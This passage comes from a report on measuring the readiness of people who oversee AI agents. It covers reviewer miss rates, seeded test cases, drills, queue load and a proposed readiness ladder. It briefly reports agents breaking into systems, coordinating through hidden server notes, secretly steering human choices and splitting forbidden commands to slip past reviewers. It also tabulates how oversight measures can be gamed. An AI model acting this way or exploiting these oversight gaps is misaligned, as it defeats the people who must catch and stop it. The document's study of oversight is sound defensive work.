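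Results from real work are scarcer. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person worked with a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced. Other agents caught many of the rest, but errors that nobody noticed were presumably not counted.

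None of these people was doing the job of an overseer at an AI company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes research on oversight for consisting largely of theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. A professional reviewer with good tools might do much better than the results in the table, or might do worse at the end of a long shift.

### Trusting a system that is usually right

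Relying on a system that is nearly always right usually makes sense, so the habit is hard to break. To establish trust, Dratsch's team first gave the radiologists ten correct suggestions, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did considerably better with wrong suggestions, but still rated only 45.5% of those mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right.

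Part of that fall reflects the help people got from correct suggestions. But wrong advice can also make people less accurate than they would be with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy well below the unaided level.

People often don't realize that they have missed an AI system's errors or been misled by them. In the programming study, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent defects they missed. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 of 185 medical students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the other students did, so they noticed its influence but couldn't reliably tell whether it had helped.

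People also often overrule algorithms that are right. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject find some tendency to distrust and overrule algorithms, even when people know the algorithm is more accurate, and that the tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Anthropic's reviewers may have made this mistake when they dismissed valid flags on training environments. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical of machines could therefore lead them to dismiss more valid flags, because the flags usually come from machines too.

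### Rare failures and long queues

Attention tends to fall as a person keeps watch, an effect that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It should be worse when there is rarely anything to find. In the programming study, participants may have relaxed quickly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after they saw the agent fail visibly, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

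The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Overall, participants who had already seen a visible failure caught about the same share of silent defects as those who hadn't (40% and 39%).

Failures are also far more common in these experiments than in real oversight. The AI was wrong at least 24% of the time in all four experiments, while Anthropic initially found three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, so a person reading every run would have read about 47,000 for each incident. The closest comparison may be flying. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies of professional pilots using automated systems. When the system missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, the pilots erred around 55% of the time, although they had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

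Even a fully alert reviewer may also have too much to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly have to approve an agent's steps stop looking closely at them. The paper bases its argument on earlier research and doesn't measure how soon this happens. In a preliminary study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, users complained that an agent's records were long and repetitive. On one task, calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, the users and the agent together got 10 of 12 attempts wrong.

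Careful checking takes time. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to fixing the defect, but a manager who allows six minutes per flag should probably expect many misses.

The programmers did better in the second half of their session than in the first, so they showed no sign of fatigue. But a single laboratory session can't measure how people perform on their fourth night shift in a row.

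### Explanations that sound right

An explanation should help a reviewer find an AI's errors, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some had no AI help. The others saw a diagnosis alone from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the model's reasoning.

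Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The bare diagnosis and the list gave smaller gains that could have been due to chance.

The radiologists weren't noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses when they saw the model's step-by-step reasoning. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the model 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the bare diagnosis. The model was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the bare diagnosis), which may explain some of the gain. Spitzer's team still found an advantage after adjusting statistically for this difference, but not when they kept only the cases where every format was equally right or equally wrong.

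The list of five was much more misleading. Radiologists followed its wrong first choice in 63% of cases when the explanation was correct and in 80% when it was incorrect. Perhaps the model seemed more thorough than it was because doctors are used to working through such lists.

Reviewers of web agents made a related mistake. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A reasonable process is some evidence of a correct answer, but the agent can still misread a price along the way.

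### Reviewers who know less than the system

People are better at deciding when to trust a machine if they can do the task well themselves. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives an example from one study. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 69%. The people classifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong, while the people judging hotel reviews changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

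The same pattern held across the 106 experiments. A person and an AI working together did better than either alone when the person was the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

Recchia's participants were right about 55% of the time before they consulted the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. They would have scored higher by copying its answers, although they would then have caught none of its errors. Recchia's team also reanalyzed an earlier experiment with more hopeful results, and concluded that people had probably succeeded there partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

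Reviewers' knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than their familiarity with AI. In the programming study, beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but an AI company choosing someone to review cyber evaluations should probably prefer a security expert who rarely uses agents to an enthusiastic user who knows little about security.

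Even experts may struggle to catch the errors of a model like Astra, which finds flaws that specialists have overlooked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to check.

### Does oversight wear away the skill it needs?

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that when a machine takes over routine work, the person who must step in if it fails loses the practice that would have prepared them to do so. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." The World Economic Forum article adds that better AI may make oversight weaker, because people hand over more of the work and get fewer chances to use their own judgment.

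The argument is plausible, and people do report losing skills. One participant in interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI wrote everything. But the argument holds only if skill fades within the time people spend relying on AI, and if reviewing requires the skill that fades. People who review transcripts all day keep practicing transcript reading, even if they forget how to write an exploit.

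Medicine has the best measurements. In a Polish study, doctors who had started using AI to help them find growths during colonoscopies found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study that had measured the loss of skill directly. The Polish researchers observed ordinary practice and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall.

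A newer trial found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimeters or more in 29.7% of procedures before using AI and 30.0% after they stopped. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI but did not clearly keep the improvement, so they seem to have neither learned much from it nor lost skill.

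In Poland, the odds of finding a growth after the introduction of AI were about 73% of what they had been (an odds ratio of 0.73). The Norwegian odds ratio for all 13 doctors was 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.11), so a fall as large as Poland's is unlikely there. But the two studies counted different kinds of growth, and the Norwegian doctors typically did only about a hundred procedures with AI. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures after AI was no longer available.

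The World Economic Forum article points out that pilots regularly have to fly without the autopilot, and recommends similar practice for people who work with AI. This precaution seems easy enough to be worth taking, even though the evidence that skills decay is mixed. The pilots' errors in the simulator don't settle the question, since even a perfectly skilled pilot can trust a faulty prompt.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

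The best recent trial can't show how much training helps people catch AI errors, because all the participants had been trained. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others across all six cases, so the loss on the three cases with flawed suggestions was probably nearer 28 points.

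NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI's suggestions. The rest could hardly have been misled by them. The training course clearly didn't protect all the doctors from being misled, but the trial included no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

Offering money didn't help Recchia's participants, though this was a weak test. The researchers told half of them about a £6 bonus, which they would earn if an AI became at least ten points more accurate by imitating their questions, but nobody earned it. A bonus for catching errors might work better.

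Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and linked each to the relevant part of the record. Reviewers were right 77% of the time with it and 73% with the old one. But the published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. They seemed to find errors faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident when they missed an error, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6 with the old interface. The new interface put a green check mark beside each requirement that the agent claimed to have met, which may have wrongly reassured them.

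AI help for the reviewer has had mixed results. Recchia and colleagues had half their participants first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those participants were 73% accurate overall, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did significantly better on the questions where the model was wrong, which matters more for oversight, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. In a second experiment, a model guided people as they researched its answers online. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and people became more confident in wrong answers after the research, whether or not they were guided.

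A second reviewer should help if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calculates that if a person catches 80% of hazards, an AI checker catches 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated, 8% get past both (0.2 × 0.4). This is a calculation, not an experimental result. If the same things fool both, and the AI misses 80% of the hazards that the person misses, 16% get past both, which is only four percentage points fewer than with the person alone.

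The X-ray experiments give some reason for optimism about pairing people with AI checkers. The agents often found problems in code and logs, while the person noticed results that made no physical sense. The agents also corrected mistakes by the person, who once said that no data had been collected when the files were already on the disk.

Companies could also reduce how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. Choosing the second system would cut the reviewers' load by about a quarter.

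The largest gain came in the programming study, which used something close to seeded cases with feedback. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, including any silent defects they had missed. They then caught 51% of silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Their confidence stayed about as high as before, even when they were wrong. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks and the software. Testing this would require a second group that went on to the later tasks without seeing its results.

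## What would an overseer-readiness gate have to measure?

A company that wanted to test its overseers would have to write most of the test itself. Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, reviewed 24 publications on measuring how competently people use generative AI, along with an earlier review of the field. None of them offered a validated test of individuals that covers everything a person must do to keep an AI agent under control. Verí lists seven skills that such a test should cover:

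- giving an agent only the permissions its task needs
- noticing when new evidence has undermined an approved plan
- keeping a known good state to return to, and choosing whether to continue, restart or escalate
- keeping whoever did the work separate from whoever reviews it
- keeping the work of parallel agents apart
- checking an agent's claim to have finished against independent evidence
- leaving failed and skipped checks visible when closing a task

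Verí had ordinary workplaces in mind, so the list leaves out much of an incident responder's job, such as halting thousands of agents or telling another organization that an agent has broken into its systems. Verí also worked alone and ran a targeted search, so there may be a suitable test that Verí missed.

AI companies don't seem to have filled the gap, at least in public. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers have planted failures in agents' transcripts to see which ones the automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI miss, but that nobody has published a similar test of the people who read the monitors' flags. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

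Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on an objective test, and found a correlation of 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156), which is close to no relationship. This result gives no reason to accept overseers' ratings of their own ability in place of a test, even though self-ratings would be the easiest substitute. The exact number means little, because the three studies come from one research program and the largest reports figures that don't quite agree with each other.

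Counting what reviewers do is not much better. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that neither activity nor confidence shows whether someone is really overseeing an agent. The programmers they studied ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Speed is also a poor measure, since the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made reviewers faster but not noticeably more accurate.

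### Putting a number on human review

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to calculate how much an AI system's reliability depends on its reviewers. In their main example, an agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. The company accepts the answer if the confidence is above some threshold and sends the case to a person if it isn't. Then:

reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × h

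Here c is the share of cases that the company accepts without review, a is the share of accepted cases that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If the company accepts 70% of cases, 84% of those are right, and reviewers get 90% of the rest right, the system is right about 86% of the time.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 AI systems that answered 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury after a scan. They chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

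A company can use the method to measure h, but nobody reviewed the cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues instead assumed that people would get 90% of them right. On that assumption, 15 of the 16 systems qualified, although one did so only by sending every case to a person.

The paper also reports how accurate the reviewers would have to be for each system to qualify, which ranges from 66% to 89%. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, employees who checked web agents judged 75% of the answers correctly. If the medical reviewers did no better than that, only five of the 15 systems would still qualify. Clinicians reading records may well do better, but nobody measured their accuracy, and the results for the other ten systems depend on it.

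Sending reviewers more work doesn't solve this problem. If they get 90% of cases right, the system's reliability can't exceed 90% at any threshold unless the agent does better than that on the cases it keeps. And if reviewers are right less often than the agent on the extra cases, more review makes the system less reliable.

A company that does measure its reviewers should allow for luck in the test results. If the reviewers get 90 of 100 test cases right, the one-sided 95% lower bound on their true accuracy is about 84%, and the cautious choice is to use 84% in the formula. Chatrath and colleagues recommend this kind of adjustment.

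### What overseers need besides skill

A low score doesn't show why a reviewer failed. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that helps explain this. They define human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks, and they would judge it by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe.

In their framework, monitoring requires that the right information be available and that the overseer notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. Intervention requires that the overseer be capable of acting, which includes having the skill, authority and willingness, and that a suitable action be feasible at the time.

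These distinctions are useful because each failure needs a different remedy. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had the information and noticed the agents' message board, but apparently misjudged what it meant. The leaders who restarted the server in July didn't have the information. Training in how to interpret alerts might have helped the on-call staff but not the leaders.

Willingness to stop a run is easy to overlook. A responder with a working stop button and written permission to press it may still hesitate because the run is expensive and the evidence is ambiguous.

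Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, filling it in revealed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. But the template has no pass marks and doesn't test overseers, and Gaube and colleagues say that evaluating whether oversight works is an open problem. Serious harms are also rare enough that a company could go years without learning whether its overseers had prevented any, so a gate has to measure things that happen more often.

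### Operators

The first measure for an operator is whether a run's real configuration matches the plan. Shortly before the run starts, someone else checks the live permissions, network access and monitors, and the company records how often they differ from what the operator wrote down.

Checking the live system matters because a safeguard can be missing for a long time without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where people chatted with its models to provide feedback. A model that Anthropic later used to scan the messages flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Almost all came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

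So the gap probably did little harm, but it lasted almost a year. If an operator had tested the filters each week with a harmless message they were supposed to block, the first one to get through would have revealed the problem.

Software can take over some of this work. Anthropic is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Once those controls work, the operator's test should focus on exceptions, such as who can switch off a safeguard and how others find out.

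An operator also needs to know the limits of the setup. Before a run, the operator could write down what the agent may do, what the monitors can't detect and what would justify stopping. An examiner could then change one fact halfway through the run, as Verí suggests. For example, the operator might approve an agent for an offline test, then learn that its software server can reach the internet. An operator who has only memorized the rules may let the run continue because it already has approval.

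The gate should also require the operator to halt a real test run, including any other agents it started, while a second person checks that nothing is still running. In July, OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the models behind the Hugging Face attack, but it found another version six days later.

### Reviewers

The most important measures of a reviewer are the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, and seeded cases can provide both. Pistillo and colleagues point out that other fields already seed cases. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of fictitious weapons to the X-rays airport screeners check, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results only the testers know.

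Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, throughout an AI company's agent activity and counting the share that gets past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This is the right measure of the whole system, but it may hardly test the reviewers, because they never see the flaws that the monitors miss. A company therefore also needs to plant some cases directly in the reviewers' queue.

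The seeded cases have to include harmless ones, because a reviewer who escalates everything will never miss a failure. Suppose ten of 1,000 flags are real failures, and a reviewer misses 5% of failures and escalates 10% of harmless cases. The reviewer will probably escalate nine or ten real failures and about 99 harmless cases. Only about one in 11 escalations will be real, and the incident responders may start to ignore them.

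Reviewers should also face these cases at their normal pace. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked company accounts that contained planted errors. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. People presumably also miss more when they can check less, so a reviewer's score with an hour per case is a poor guide to what the same reviewer will catch in five minutes.

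### How many seeded cases are enough?

If a reviewer's true miss rate is p, the chance of catching all of n seeded cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At 95% confidence, a reviewer who catches 20 cases out of 20 could still have a miss rate of almost 14%. It takes 59 cases without a miss to show that the rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

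Requiring a perfect score would fail many good reviewers. Someone who misses only 2% of failures has about a 30% chance of catching 59 in a row. A longer test that allows a few mistakes is fairer. A reviewer who misses no more than four cases in 181 has also shown a miss rate below 5%, and a reviewer with a 2% miss rate would pass that test about 70% of the time.

Testing reviewers on enough cases could take months, though. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 transcripts a week from the company's offline monitoring. If the company added five seeded cases a week, it would need 12 weeks to reach 59 cases and more than a year to reach 299. That would measure the reviewers as a group, and testing each of them to the same standard would take several times as long. The company would probably have released a new model by then. Separate test sessions would be quicker,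 but reviewers would know they were taking a test.

The formula also depends on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. Twenty versions of the same trick are much closer to one case than to 20.
- Everyone in the group has the same miss rate. If four reviewers catch everything and a fifth misses a quarter of failures, the average is a respectable 5%, as long as they share the work equally.
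- Reviewers treat seeded cases like any others. If they can recognize a test, the result will be too good.
- Seeded cases resemble real ones.

The last assumption is the most important. If it is wrong, adding more seeded cases won't fix the estimate. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of failures like the seeded ones but 70% of a subtler kind that the test leaves out. If a fifth of real failures are subtle, the true miss rate is 18% (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 70%), while the test would show about 5%.

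Failures that somebody has already noticed are the easiest source of seeded cases, but they are likely to be the obvious ones. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) covers 100,000 chatbot transcripts, 63% of which involved a failure. A monitor that relied on overt signs, such as a user complaining or correcting the AI, would have caught only 12% of the failures. The failures were everyday mistakes, and deliberate sabotage by an agent might be even harder to see.

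A company could improve the seeded cases by paying outsiders to invent new ones. It could also have experts slowly reread a random sample of transcripts that reviewers had cleared. If the experts found real failures unlike any of the seeded ones, the published miss rate would be too low.

### Incident responders

For responders, the basic measures are how long they take to detect a problem, stop it, escalate it and notify anyone affected. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Almost 90% of the delay came after the review began, yet a company could truthfully advertise only the three-minute response.

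They suggest adding up the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the review, and from the review to the fix. This total leaves out notification, which took at least 29 days in the Medicare case, so a gate should time that too.

The slowest result deserves as much attention as the average. If a team takes ten minutes to stop an agent in each of nine drills and four hours in the tenth, its average is 33 minutes and its median is ten, but neither figure shows that the agent once had four hours to act before the team stopped it.

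Records of real incidents can't give a reliable detection time, because they include only the problems that somebody found. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one agent system, acknowledges this about its own data. In June 2026, Anthropic's records would have contained no detection time for the April break-in, because nobody at the company knew about it.

Unannounced drills avoid this problem because the organizers know exactly when the trouble began. Some alerts should be ambiguous, like the port sweep in June, and some should be harmless. At least a few drills should happen at night with the usual manager out of reach. The company could also arrange to send a partner organization a mock notification to see whether it reaches someone who can act on it. Someone outside the responding team has to be able to call off the drill if a real emergency begins.

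### Teams

Staffing is the simplest team measure. A company can record the share of hours when enough qualified people are on duty, and should report nights and holidays separately. A team that is fully staffed 95% of the time is still understaffed for more than eight hours a week.

To test handover, the organizers could give one shift an important fact and see whether the next shift knows it and acts on it. For instance, they could tell the evening team that an agent has been leaving notes on a shared server, then ask the morning team to approve a restart. Something similar went wrong at OpenAI before the July restart, when the leaders didn't know what their colleagues had already seen.

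Authority to stop a run is harder to measure because almost any company will say its staff have it. A drill can show whether a junior responder is willing to halt a run that looks expensive. The company's records can show what happened to people who stopped a real run that turned out to be harmless. If they received worse reviews or fewer promotions, their colleagues will have noticed. If nobody has ever stopped a run unnecessarily, people are probably waiting too long to stop runs.

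The managers who approve restarts and releases need testing too. Pistillo and colleagues suggest giving them deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many they override. They cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting. That figure would be more informative if we knew how often people would choose the same option without the agent, but it is high enough to make the test worthwhile.

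### From separate scores to one result

Suppose a team detects 90% of dangerous actions, escalates 80% of those, and stops 70% of the escalated actions in time. The average of the three rates is 80%, but the team stops only about half of the dangerous actions (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504).

Verí proposes that an overseer should have to pass each part separately, so that strength in one skill cannot make up for weakness in another. That seems right for safety work, although Verí notes that nobody has tested whether such rules lead to better decisions. The gate also needs a minimum for the whole chain, because a team that just met a 70% minimum at all three steps would stop only 34% of dangerous actions.

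Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one is measured on the cases that got through the previous step. A company that tests responders on alerts that arrive immediately may overestimate the last rate, because real alerts sometimes arrive after the agent has had hours to spread.

Full drills, from the agent's first action to the stop, avoid this but provide fewer results. If a team stops 15 of 30 drills in time, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 31% to 69%. It makes sense to use the separate tests to find the weak step and the full drills to check the total.

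### How much work can a review queue take?

Reviewers can pass every test and still fail because they don't reach a flag in time. Suppose flags arrive at random and take a reviewer ten minutes each on average, with some much quicker and others much slower. In a standard model of queues, the average wait before the reviewer opens a flag is:

average wait = 10 minutes × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time that flags take up. The wait grows very quickly as the reviewer gets busier.

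| Flags per hour | Time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 10 minutes |
| 4.5 | 75% | 30 minutes |
| 5.4 | 90% | 90 minutes |
| 5.7 | 95% | 190 minutes |

About a third of the flags already wait longer than half an hour, even though the reviewer is busy only 75% of the time. The waits would be longer in a real incident, because its flags would tend to arrive together.

False alarms alone can fill a review queue. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, or 10,000 in every million. When agents produce more than people can check, reviewers skim, the queue stalls, or the team lowers its standards.

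Anthropic's monitoring flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The programmers in Dissanayake's study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect. At that pace, reviewing every flagged transcript would take 18,000 hours a week, or 600 people reviewing for 30 hours each. Anthropic instead uses AI to filter and summarize the flags, and people read about one in 2,000. Some filtering is clearly necessary, but the filter then makes most of the decisions, and a readiness rating for the human reviewers covers only the flags it passes to them.

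At 10.8 minutes each, ten full-time reviewers could read the 5,000 flags from a large incident in three weeks. Pistillo and colleagues warn that clearing them could take years at 50 a week, but this probably overstates the problem, as they partly concede, because 50 may be how many flags the filter usually passes on rather than the most that people could read. Three weeks is still far too slow for an incident that develops over hours, so the responders would have to stop the agents first and read the flags afterwards.

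### How each measure could be gamed

| Measure | How to game it | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Check the written plan instead of the live system | An outsider attempts a forbidden connection |
| Known limits | Memorize the expected answers | The examiner changes a fact halfway through |
| Ability to halt | Stop only the agents that are easy to see | A second person lists everything still running |
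| Miss rate | Plant easy cases or warn the reviewers | Outsiders write the cases, and experts reread cleared transcripts |
| False-alarm rate | Record unnecessary escalations as "precautionary" | A second reader classifies the original flags |
| Response times | Start the clock late or leave out bad drills | Automatic timestamps and a numbered list of all drills |
| Staffing | Count people who are also covering another job | An unannounced page to everyone on duty |
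| Handover | Have the next shift sign a form | Questions to the next shift about open problems |
| Authority to stop | Write a policy that nobody dares to use | Career records of people who made unnecessary stops |
| Override rate | Plant proposals that are obviously bad | Outsiders write the proposals and include sound ones |
| Queue time | Close flags without reading them | Seeded cases among the flags closed fastest |

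A less noticeable way to improve a score is to change what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026) reports an audit of three AI products that write up doctors' appointments. Changing only the review standard moved the share of notes with a flagged error from 28% to 97%. An AI company could similarly cut its reviewers' miss rate by counting only catastrophic failures. That definition might be reasonable, but a miss rate is of little use unless the company publishes the definition with it and keeps the definition fixed between tests.

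### An illustrative ladder

The five stages below are original to this reference. No company or standards body uses them, and their numbers are judgments that better evidence might change.

| Stage | Evidence | What cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Named and authorized | A list of people and deputies for every role; written authority to stop a run; proof that their accounts can do it | Someone leaves, or loses access or authority |
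| 2. Able to do the job | Each person passes a practical test with the current tools | New tools, or three months without practice |
| 3. Proven on unfamiliar cases | Operators pass a changed scenario; reviewers show a miss rate below 5% with an acceptable false-alarm rate; responders sort real alerts from false ones | A new model, a new kind of misbehavior, or six months |
| 4. Proven as a team | Unannounced drills run from the first action to a mock notification, across a change of shift | A reorganization, or the loss of a quarter of the team |
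| 5. Proven under load | The team passes again at peak volume, at night and with several alerts at once | Workload rises above the tested level |

A team's rating would be the highest stage for which every role had current evidence, both for that stage and for all the stages below it. Excellent reviewers couldn't raise the rating of a team whose operators had never halted a run. The stages are only ranks, like technology readiness levels, so averaging them wouldn't make sense.

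If a change cancels a stage, the team would fall back to the stage below it. A new model would return the team to stage 2, where people still know how to use their tools but haven't shown they can catch this model's failures. Some changes don't require a new test. Chatrath and colleagues recalculate their results from existing records when only the target changes, but run the agent again when the agent or its tools change. An AI company could likewise apply a stricter pass mark to last month's drills without repeating them.

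The six-month limit is a guess, and it may be too long for frontier models. The 5% limit is also arbitrary. A company might reasonably accept a higher miss rate for an agent that can only edit documents and demand a much lower one for an agent that can find and exploit software flaws.

Stage 1 is worth including, even though it may look easy, because OpenAI might have struggled to reach it in August 2026, when it was still clarifying who could stop a run. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's staff ended every run within an hour of an unexpected alert, which is some evidence for stage 4. But the institute would not have held that stage, because its operators had left the evaluation without live monitoring.

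## Could readiness gates be joined to capability thresholds, and who would enforce them?

A company could join readiness gates to capability thresholds by capping each deployment at the lower of two limits. The safeguard limit is the widest use that the company's safeguards would make acceptable for a model this capable, assuming everyone operates them properly. The oversight limit is the widest use that the company's overseers have shown they can handle.

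allowed deployment = the lower of (safeguard limit, oversight limit)

Company frameworks already produce something like the safeguard limit, and the oversight limit would test what they assume about human oversight. Because the rule takes the lower of the two limits, either a filter that lets attacks through or a night shift that ignores its pager would restrict the deployment, however well the other part worked.

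### The rule as a table

"Deployment" has to include tests and internal use. The 2026 incidents happened while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute were running agents internally, so a gate that applied only to public releases would not have covered any of those incidents.

The table combines OpenAI's two capability levels with the illustrative five-stage ladder for overseers. No company uses it, and many of the entries could reasonably go a row higher or lower.

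| Team's stage | Model below High | Model at High | Model at Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Named and authorized | Internal use | Sealed tests | No runs |
| 2. Able to do the job | General release | Internal use | Sealed tests |
| 3. Proven on unfamiliar cases | General release | Limited release | Internal use |
| 4. Proven as a team | General release | General release | Limited release |
| 5. Proven under load | General release | General release | General release |

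In a sealed test, the model has no route to the internet or to other organizations' systems, and someone other than the operator has checked this on the live machines. A limited release goes to a small group of vetted users.

A team returns to stage 2 when it gets a new model, so the table has to permit some use of a Critical model at that stage. Otherwise, the overseers could never practice on it. This carries some risk. OpenAI also intended the ExploitGym agents to have no internet access.

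Passing both limits doesn't prove that a system is safe, because two mediocre safeguards can together let too many attacks through. If a filter blocks 90% of attacks and the overseers stop 90% of the rest, 1% succeed. If both rates are 70%, 9% succeed. A company would still need a target for the whole system.

The rule also assumes that the developer can monitor the model and switch it off. Once a company publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, its overseers can do neither, so their readiness stage indicates almost nothing about the risk. The decision to release the weights would have to depend on the safeguard limit alone.

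### An imagined release

Suppose a company finishes a model that meets the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and its safeguards do well enough in testing to justify general release. The company's overseers had reached stage 5 with the previous model but are back at stage 2 with the new one, so for now the company may run it only in sealed tests. Its engineers would like to use the new model to write code, but they have to keep using the old one.

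The reviewers take a test with 181 planted failures and can miss at most four. They miss 11, mostly cases where the agent split a forbidden command across several files. After a week of practice, they take a test with different cases and miss three. The operators and responders pass their own tests, the team reaches stage 3, and the engineers get their model.

The unannounced drills come next. In one, the evening shift learns that an agent has found a stored password but doesn't tell the night shift, which approves a restart. The company changes its handover procedure and repeats the drills, and the team reaches stage 4. About 100 security firms can now use the model.

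The company then simulates the traffic it expects from general release. Each reviewer receives 5.4 flags an hour, and each flag takes ten minutes to review. Under the queue model used earlier, the average flag waits 90 minutes. The team fails stage 5, so the oversight limit stays at limited release even though the safeguard limit is higher.

Managers could respond by hiring enough reviewers to halve each person's flags, which would cut the average wait to about eight minutes. They could also have software halt flagged tasks automatically until someone is free to review them, or release a version that answers questions but can't run code or use the internet. The company would count that version as a separate deployment with its own safeguard limit, and it would presumably produce far fewer flags.

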